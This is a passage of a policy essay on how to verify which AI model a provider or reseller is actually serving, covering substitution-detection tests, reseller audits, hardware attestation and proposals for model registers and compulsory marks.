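Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra, could have answered a quarter of the requests almost unnoticed. Even these figures probably overstate how well the test works, because the researchers chose the questions using answers from the same cheap models.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a more sensitive method. It measures how improbable each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. A change of settings tends to shift all the answers together, while an occasional substitute adds a few very improbable ones, so the method corrects for the overall shift and counts the remaining outliers. When a provider replaced 10 per cent of answers, a test of 200 requests, costing under 16 cents, detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13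 of 16 trial settings. In one of the other three, which used an earlier release of the same model, the test never detected replacement at 10 per cent, and detected it only 7 per cent of the time when a quarter of the answers were replaced. The method also needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT.

### Audits of resellers

Some companies resell access to well-known models, often at a discount or in countries where the developers do not sell. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 resembled a different model from the one advertised. In a trial with known models, their method wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3 per cent of the time. Some of the 187 papers may therefore have reported results for the wrong model.

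Some of the 11 matches are still hard to believe. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini looked like GPT-4o, and one sold as GPT-5-mini looked like GPT-5. A dishonest seller would have no reason to supply the more expensive model. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A model with 9 billion weights should have done far worse. Either the matches were wrong or the services sent only some of the requests to the small model.

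Wu and colleagues tested 20 resellers in the autumn of 2026 and found unexpected differences at nine. Seven of the nine resellers were among the ten cheapest, and two were among the ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 7 per cent of the time, so a higher price is weak reassurance.

When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of reseller and model, seven gained or lost a flag. One reseller that had passed now sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered correctly, so it may have been sending part of its traffic to an older model.

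Customers can lose money even if the model is genuine. For identical requests, five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of the five, and that reseller had charged for the extra tokens.

### Gemma under the name of Llama

Companies that host open models under their own names did better. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identified models from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a bird". Most models give similar answers, but each also has a few unusual ones that it repeats. Forty answers were enough to pick the right model out of 94 about 92.5 per cent of the time. Parikh then spent $7.20 testing 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts. Ninety-two matched the advertised model. *AgentProv* (2026) found that nine OpenAI models gave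 matching results through OpenRouter and through OpenAI itself.

The best-documented substitution is one of Parikh's four exceptions. A host advertised Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but the answers closely matched Google's Gemma 4. Two of three replies also identified the model as Gemma 4, though this alone would be weak evidence because models often misstate their identity. The bills were further evidence of Gemma 4, since each family of models splits text into tokens differently and the token count for the same message therefore differs between families.

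| Message | Suspect endpoint | Gemma 4 elsewhere | Llama 4 Maverick elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the date | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Asking for its hidden instructions | 43 | 43 | 40 |
| Asking its name and maker | 24 | 24 | 21 |

Parikh told the host and OpenRouter on 14 October 2026. The host replied that it served Meta's official release but did not explain the token counts. OpenRouter found the requests in its own records and reproduced the counts the next day. By 20 October the endpoint had disappeared from the marketplace.

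The other three exceptions are less clear. The first, an endpoint for Kimi K2.5, looked like the older Kimi K2, but so did other hosts' K2.5 when Parikh turned off its reasoning, the steps a model works through before it answers. The second was Mistral's own service, which may have been running a newer release under an older name or adding a hidden instruction. Parikh could not identify the model behind the third, which was sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash.

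Nearly half the resellers' endpoints or services failed in the first two audits, compared with about 4 per cent of the hosts' endpoints in Parikh's audit. Differences in method may explain much of that gap, and none of the auditors drew a random sample. Still, it makes sense that hosts would be more careful on a marketplace that names them and where rivals serve the same weights.

### Innocent differences

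An honest provider can also fail these tests. The rounding differences that can change a quantised file can also change a model's answers, and these differences can depend on how many other requests arrive at once. Cai and colleagues set several services and their own computers to choose the most probable word every time, which should have removed the randomness. Across 100 questions, every service gave at least one answer that did not exactly match the local copy's.

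Wrong settings probably cause more trouble. When users complained that Moonshot's Kimi models scored badly on other companies' servers, Moonshot traced many cases to wrong settings for how randomly the model picks its words. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces public tests for finding such errors. The full set takes about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight GPUs each. In *Token Arena* (2026), 19 endpoints for the same open model, gpt-oss-120B, differed by up to 9.5 points on a mathematics test.

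Many providers also add a system prompt, a hidden instruction before the user's message. According to Parikh, *AgentProv* showed that such a prompt made Gao and colleagues' test wrongly reject honest models 67 per cent of the time. To reduce these false alarms, TokenRhythm compared each service with the claimed model under 16 to 19 reasonable settings instead of one. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on all 26 honest endpoints, but Gao and colleagues' test, adjusted the same way, could no longer detect a provider that replaced a tenth of its answers.

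A reseller may deliberately run the right weights with the wrong settings. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 per cent of medical questions correctly through Google but about 37 per cent through three resellers, although its fingerprint matched at all three. They suspect the resellers had cut the model's reasoning to save money.

A provider can make the test much more sensitive by revealing the random numbers it used to choose each word. Anyone with the model's weights can then repeat the choices and compare each one with the provider's output. In *DiFR* (2025), this method reliably detected wrong settings using 5,000 to 10,000 tokens of output.

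### Letting the hardware report the model

Hardware attestation gives the user something closer to a mark on the barrel. It relies on processors that can protect a program from the company that owns the computer. Designs differ, but the check usually goes like this:

1. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine, a protected area of memory that its own staff cannot read or alter. The processor hashes the software as it loads.
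2. The GPU starts in a similar protected mode and signs a report of its own. The two chips encrypt everything they send each other.
3. The program that will answer questions hashes the model's weights. In a system that *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes, it refuses to load any file whose hash is not on a fixed list.
4. The user's software sends a new random number. The processor signs a report containing that number, which stops the provider from reusing an old report, along with the hashes and the program's public key.
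5. The user's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate. It compares the program's hash with the published code and the weights' hash with the one the developer published.
6. The user sends the question over an encrypted connection that only the program holding the matching secret key can read.

The processor attests to which program is running, and that program computes a hash of the weights. As *Attestable Audit* (2026) explains, the user can trust the hash because anyone can read the code that computed it. The code therefore has to be public, though the weights can stay secret. If the developer of a secret model publishes no hash, the user can tell only whether the weights have changed since the last check. A host that quantises an open model also needs a trustworthy hash for the quantised copy.

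The system prompt can still change the answers. To address this, the design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) signs a statement for each answer, covering the weights, the system prompt, the question and the reply. London's coopers marked the barrel, but nothing connected a particular cup of ale to it.

Users have to trust that the chip makers, usually NVIDIA together with Intel or AMD, designed the protection well and kept their signing keys safe, and that the public code has no serious flaw. The provider has the chips in its own building, so it has plenty of time to look for a weakness.

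The slowdown is fairly small. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on an NVIDIA H100 and found that it produced 15 per cent less output with one user, but under 3 per cent less with 64 at once. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report a loss of 1 to 3 per cent on newer chips with careful configuration, and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. They work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and did not test whether the protection holds against an attack.

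NVIDIA's last three generations of data-centre GPUs support attestation, so many providers could offer it. Wu and colleagues tested 20 resellers and found no support for it in their ordinary services, and few leading developers, if any, seem to offer it on their main APIs.

### Mathematical proofs

A provider could instead send a cryptographic proof that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer. The user would not have to trust the chip maker, and a zero-knowledge proof would keep the weights secret. But these proofs take a lot of computing. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. Newer systems are faster, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large language models as substantial. Current figures for the computing needed with a leading model are hard to find, and no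 provider in these audits offered such proofs.

### Evidence for a penalty

A failed comparison of answers justifies questioning the provider, but not fining it. At TokenRhythm's highest false-alarm rate, about seven in 100 endpoints serving the advertised model would fail, and an honest provider could fail every time if its system prompt changes the model's answers.

The evidence against the Maverick host is much stronger because the token counts do not depend on the model's style, and the marketplace confirmed them from its own records. This evidence would probably be enough to justify removing the endpoint from a marketplace. Before imposing a fine, a court should also see the host's logs and the files on its servers, which would show whether the host cheated or connected the wrong model by mistake.

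Attestation could support a penalty more directly, but a provider that secretly substituted another model would send no report rather than a signed one naming the wrong model. The rule would therefore have to punish providers that promised attestation and failed to supply a valid report, much as London fined brewers for selling ale in unmarked casks. That offence would be easy to prove, since anyone can check whether a signature is valid. Honest providers could also answer a false accusation with the signed reports for the disputed replies.

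## Who would keep a register of models and punish false marks?

In 1420 the City of London could enforce its rule about marks because it had power over nearly everyone the rule affected. No government has the same range of powers over AI models.

| Power | Over casks | Over AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the makers | 48 names on the list of 1420 | Governments know the few companies that train the largest models, but not most of the people who modify them |
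| Register | One list, with a drawing of each mark | Several partial records, mostly of companies or uses |
| Search | The coopers' wardens, later with an officer of the mayor | The EU can inspect some companies' premises |
| Seizure | Officials burnt the cask | A hub can delete its own copy |
| Fines | Makers and sellers both had workshops in the City | Effective only against people with money or business in the country |

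The biggest difference is in seizure, because burning a barrel destroyed it, but deleting a model from a hub leaves every downloaded copy working. The EU's main AI law, whose current text is set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines recalling an AI system as getting it returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. But someone who has downloaded a model's weights can return one copy and keep another.

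### What the present laws register

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and the systems people build with them. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation (European Commission, *Article 53*), but they have to give it to the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for these models, only "upon request" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 53*). They must also inform companies that build on the model. *Annex XII* lists what these companies should receive, including the model's intended tasks, release date and methods of distribution (Springlex). The Act does not require a hash of the weights.

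Open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the Act classes them as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. Developers must notify the European Commission of systemic-risk models, and the Commission must publish a list of them. This list is the EU's closest equivalent to a register of models, but it covers only the largest ones.

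The EU's better-known database is for high-risk systems, such as those used in education, policing and migration. A provider enters its contact details, the system's trade name and any other reference that identifies the system. The provider could use a hash as that reference, but the Act doesn't require one. Each entry describes a product for a particular use, so the same model could be used in the systems listed in many entries or none.

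Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the Commission wanted to stop requiring registration from providers who decide that their own system in one of these fields is not high-risk. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, kept the duty but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to summarise in public why the system is exempt, but they must still write down their reasoning and show it to authorities who ask. The same law postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so the database may stay fairly empty until then.

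New York will register large developers under its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a covered model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, the statement must give the developer's names, offices, main owners and three contacts. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes. The state will publish the list of developers, without the contacts.

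In New York, a developer that fails to file, or to correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is about 0.07 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. A cooper who stayed off London's register risked five years of a clerk's pay. New York can also impose other penalties, and most large companies will probably register anyway because their absence would be obvious.

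New York is still hiring people to enforce the RAISE Act. Spangler reported in September that the state's new AI oversight office had its first full-time hire (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The act lets the oversight office decide what else a disclosure statement must contain, so New York could probably ask for hashes of model weights without passing a new law.

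California has no such register. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Developers must also publish a short report on each new frontier model, giving the model's release date and intended uses. Companies post these reports on their own websites, and there is no official list to check them against.

China registers algorithms and services. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes rules that began in 2021 and later expanded to generative AI. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must file their name, the service's field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the system, announced in April 2024 that apps should also display the name and filing number of the generative model they use. Of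 all these rules, the display requirement is the most like London's rule for brewers, because it applies to a business that uses somebody else's model. But the number identifies a filed service, and users cannot check that the weights behind it are still the ones the provider filed.

| Record | What it lists | Does it identify particular weights? |
|---|---|---|
| EU database | High-risk systems, by use | No |
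| EU list of systemic-risk models | The largest models | By name only |
| New York's register | Large developers | No |
| California's SB 53 | No official list | No |
| China's filings | Algorithms and services | By name and filing number only |

An inspector who found an unlabelled file of weights could not look it up in any of these records the way a London official could look up the mark on a barrel.

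### The case for a national register

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed that governments register models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities, but would keep the weights. A developer that gave false information could lose its registration, and it would be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model.

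The argument for a register is that officials learn about new models mainly from what companies choose to tell them, and cannot enforce existing laws on exports or biological weapons without knowing who has built which models. Hadfield and her co-authors also expect a register to help investigators, since honest companies would sign up and those that did not would stand out.

A register like this might not help anyone trace a file. The proposal doesn't include hashes, though they would fit it well because a hash identifies the weights without revealing them. McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, later developed the design further. They suggest a public identifier for each registered model, a digital certificate and a logo that developers could display. But to save work, they would let developers group models into families and keep full information only on the most capable. A certificate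 for a whole family would not show which model a customer was using.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should regulate large developers rather than particular models or uses. New York's register takes much the same approach. This approach makes sense if the main worry is how a company behaves while it builds and tests its models. It works less well once a company has published the weights, because most of the people who then alter and redeploy them are not large developers.

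Another early idea, from the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), was to track the data centres capable of training frontier models and check who rents them, to establish a chain of provenance. This could reveal who trained a large model, but altering one takes much less computing. Stripping the safeguards from a powerful Chinese model costs only a few thousand dollars, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), and a job that small would hardly stand out in a data centre.

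Third Way's *Check Before Launch* goes further and calls for mandatory government vetting of frontier models. Vetting would add something like an inspection mark and require many more inspectors. The US government's testing centre has a budget of $15 million, which Third Way considers too little to assess models reliably.

### Why a buyer might ask about the base model

The House committee's figure comes from a report of 20 November 2026 on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Republican chairs of two House committees wrote it after a seven-month investigation that drew on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. They compare the models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They expect models to be harder to find than the equipment, because a company can adapt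 a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so an official could not have traced the models by searching their accounts for such payments.

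Customers of such companies could have several reasons to ask which model a product is built on. The most practical one applies to models from any country. If researchers find a flaw in a base model, its derivatives may have the same flaw, and a customer who doesn't know the base can't tell whether the warning applies. Another reason is that replacing a model can take a long time. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one that it had built into a larger system. The chairmen note that some Chinese developers have begun to require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, so a product that depends on one of these models could suddenly become more expensive or have to change.

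The chairmen also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. If they are right, a buyer has more reason to ask where a model came from, because testing it would not be enough. London's brewers had the same problem with barrels made from old soap casks.

However, a model's country of origin is a crude guide to any of this. The committees acknowledge that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. In August, *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, quoted experts who called the inquiry politically driven and predicted higher costs for American companies and consumers. The inquiry was plainly about competition with China as well as security, but the customers' reasons for asking would be just as good if the base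 model came from France.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the chairmen's twelve recommendations. These include a standard for model provenance, an AI bill of materials, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The ban would depend on the other two, since an agency can't exclude a base model that its contractor hasn't identified.

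The Trump administration has considered a simpler measure, which would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Officials hoped this "name and shame" campaign would discourage the practice without a ban. It was unclear whether the plan would go ahead. To act on a warning about a flaw, a customer would need to know which version of the model a company had used and how the company had changed it, and a notice that only mentioned Chinese AI would include neither.

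### Objections to compulsory marks

Compulsory marking would burden small developers proportionately more. A large company would barely notice the time it takes to compute a hash and fill in a form, but a student who fine-tunes a model over a weekend might not publish it because of the extra work. The usual answer is to exempt small developers, as both the 2023 proposal and New York's law do by setting a high threshold. But this also exempts most of the people who make derivatives, so most of the chain that a buyer would want to trace could go unmarked. A better compromise might be to require small developers only to sign the model and name its base, and to require the long form only from companies that train models from scratch.

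Marks would also make it harder to publish anonymously. A researcher may have good reasons to hide from an employer or a government, and a confidential register would not reassure someone who fears the government that runs it. The researcher could sign with a key under an invented name, which would let users see that two models came from the same person but would leave nobody identifiable to fine. In London, a cooper could mark a cask he had not built. In the same way, a university or company willing to answer for an anonymous model could check and sign it. Models that nobody would vouch for could still circulate among researchers and hobbyists.

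Critics may suspect that large companies would use a register to keep out competitors, as guilds sometimes did with their rules. Hadfield was a policy adviser to OpenAI when she co-wrote the 2023 proposal, which will not reassure them. In reply, McKernon and colleagues recommend that governments run the register themselves, ask for as little information as possible and attach no licence or mandatory standard.

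This reply is weaker if using an unregistered model is illegal, as both proposals intend for models above the threshold. The 2023 proposal would also let the government remove a developer from the register for inadequate disclosure. With that power, an official could take a model off the market, much like revoking a licence. To keep the register from becoming a licensing system, the law would have to require the registrar to accept every complete entry automatically and leave removals to a court.

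Millions of unmarked copies are already in circulation, and no register can remove them. In June 2026, the US government used an export control directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 worldwide, as Third Way describes. It could do this because Anthropic runs the model on computers it controls. A similar order to Moonshot about Kimi K3 would not affect copies people have already downloaded.

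Lawmakers usually deal with old products by exempting them. The EU's high-risk rules will apply to most older systems only after a significant change in design, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. McKernon and colleagues would set their threshold high enough to exclude models that existed when they wrote. London made no exception for old casks, so a cooper had to vouch for them. Similarly, anyone who wanted to use older weights in business could register their hash and take responsibility for them.

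Some developers will ignore the rule. Hadfield and her co-authors expect a refusal to register to attract attention, but it will do so only if registration is normal. A developer abroad may have no duty to register, so its absence from an American list would not be suspicious. Even New York's law, which applies to anyone who operates a large model partly in the state, may not cover a company that publishes weights in Hangzhou and leaves customers to run them. Regulating those customers would be easier.

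### A brewer's rule for models

A modern version of London's rule for brewers would require three groups to refuse unmarked models: hosts (hubs and companies that run models for others), businesses that deploy models in their own products, and public bodies that buy AI. The mark would be a signature by someone on an official register, covering the hash of the weights, with a statement of the base model.

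McKernon and colleagues propose a version of this for large models and expect it to work best between businesses. Customers would demand proof of registration from their suppliers, who would demand it from their own suppliers, so the government would need fewer inspectors. That would suit a small office like New York's, which made its first full-time hire in September.

The proposed duty on businesses applies only to models above the registration threshold, and a buyer may struggle to tell which those are. An unmarked file could be a small original model or a cut-down copy of a very large one, and the buyer cannot tell from its size how much computing went into training it. London's rule had no such threshold. To be as easy to enforce, the duty would probably have to cover every general-purpose language model that businesses deploy.

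Some examples show whom the duty would reach.

| Case | What the duty would do |
|---|---|
| Airbnb runs customised Qwen models | Airbnb would need Alibaba's signature on the original weights, or would have to register them and answer for them itself |
| A contractor sells the government a product with an undisclosed base model | The agency could refuse the product, or cancel the contract if the contractor had lied |
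| Somebody uploads an altered copy of another group's model, as the Llama3-V team did | The hub would refuse it until a registered person signed it, but that person could still lie about its origin |
| A host advertises one model and serves another | Very little, unless inspectors could examine the servers or the host had promised hardware attestation |
| A foreign company offers a chatbot over the internet | Business customers would have to ask for its marks, but private users could carry on |
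| A criminal runs a downloaded model at home | Nothing |

A register leaves a serious gap because criminals would not check it before using a model. The House report describes breaches at several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. London's rule had a similar gap because it did not cover people who brewed for themselves, but their unmarked barrels could hardly harm a stranger.

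A foreign developer such as Alibaba may see no reason to join an American register, and then the first American company to use its weights would have to sign and vouch for them. The EU AI Act has a similar role, the importer, who brings a foreign company's AI system to the EU market. However, the Act's definitions of importer and distributor mention only systems, so a hub that offers weights alone seems to fall outside both.

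Vouching would also attract people with nothing to lose. A company with no assets could sign thousands of models for a small fee and close when the first complaint arrived. A register would need some safeguard, such as a deposit or insurance, which would again be harder on small firms.

A duty to refuse unmarked models would catch missing marks, but someone would have to check for false ones. If a supplier registered a fine-tuned Qwen as its own invention, the signature would be valid and the entry would look complete. Inspectors could compare the model's weights with those of well-known models, using fingerprints like those Zhu, Zeng and their colleagues developed. The wardens made a similar check when they measured casks that already had a cooper's mark. Inspectors would need a legal right to see the weights, and they would still miss distilled models.

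The chance of such a check determines how large the fine has to be. Suppose a supplier gains $2 million in contracts by hiding the base model and would keep the money even if caught. If one false entry in ten is detected, the fine has to exceed $20 million to make hiding unprofitable. A penalty of $1,000 a day, New York's rate for a false disclosure, would take about 55 years to reach that sum. If inspectors tested enough models to catch eight in ten, the fine would have to exceed only $2.5 million.

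If hubs that host models were fined for every unmarked model they offered, but not for removing lawful ones, they would remove any model they had doubts about. It would be safer to let them carry unmarked models with a clear label, and to fine them only for displaying a mark they had not checked. The duty to refuse unmarked models would then fall on businesses and public bodies, which choose only a few models at a time and so can ask questions about each one.

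Public buyers could start requiring evidence of a model's origin without any new power over developers or hubs. An agency can already require by contract that a supplier name the base model, provide a signed list of files and let the agency test the weights. This would not affect a company that never sells to the government, but a supplier that has prepared these records for one agency could give them to its other customers at little extra cost.
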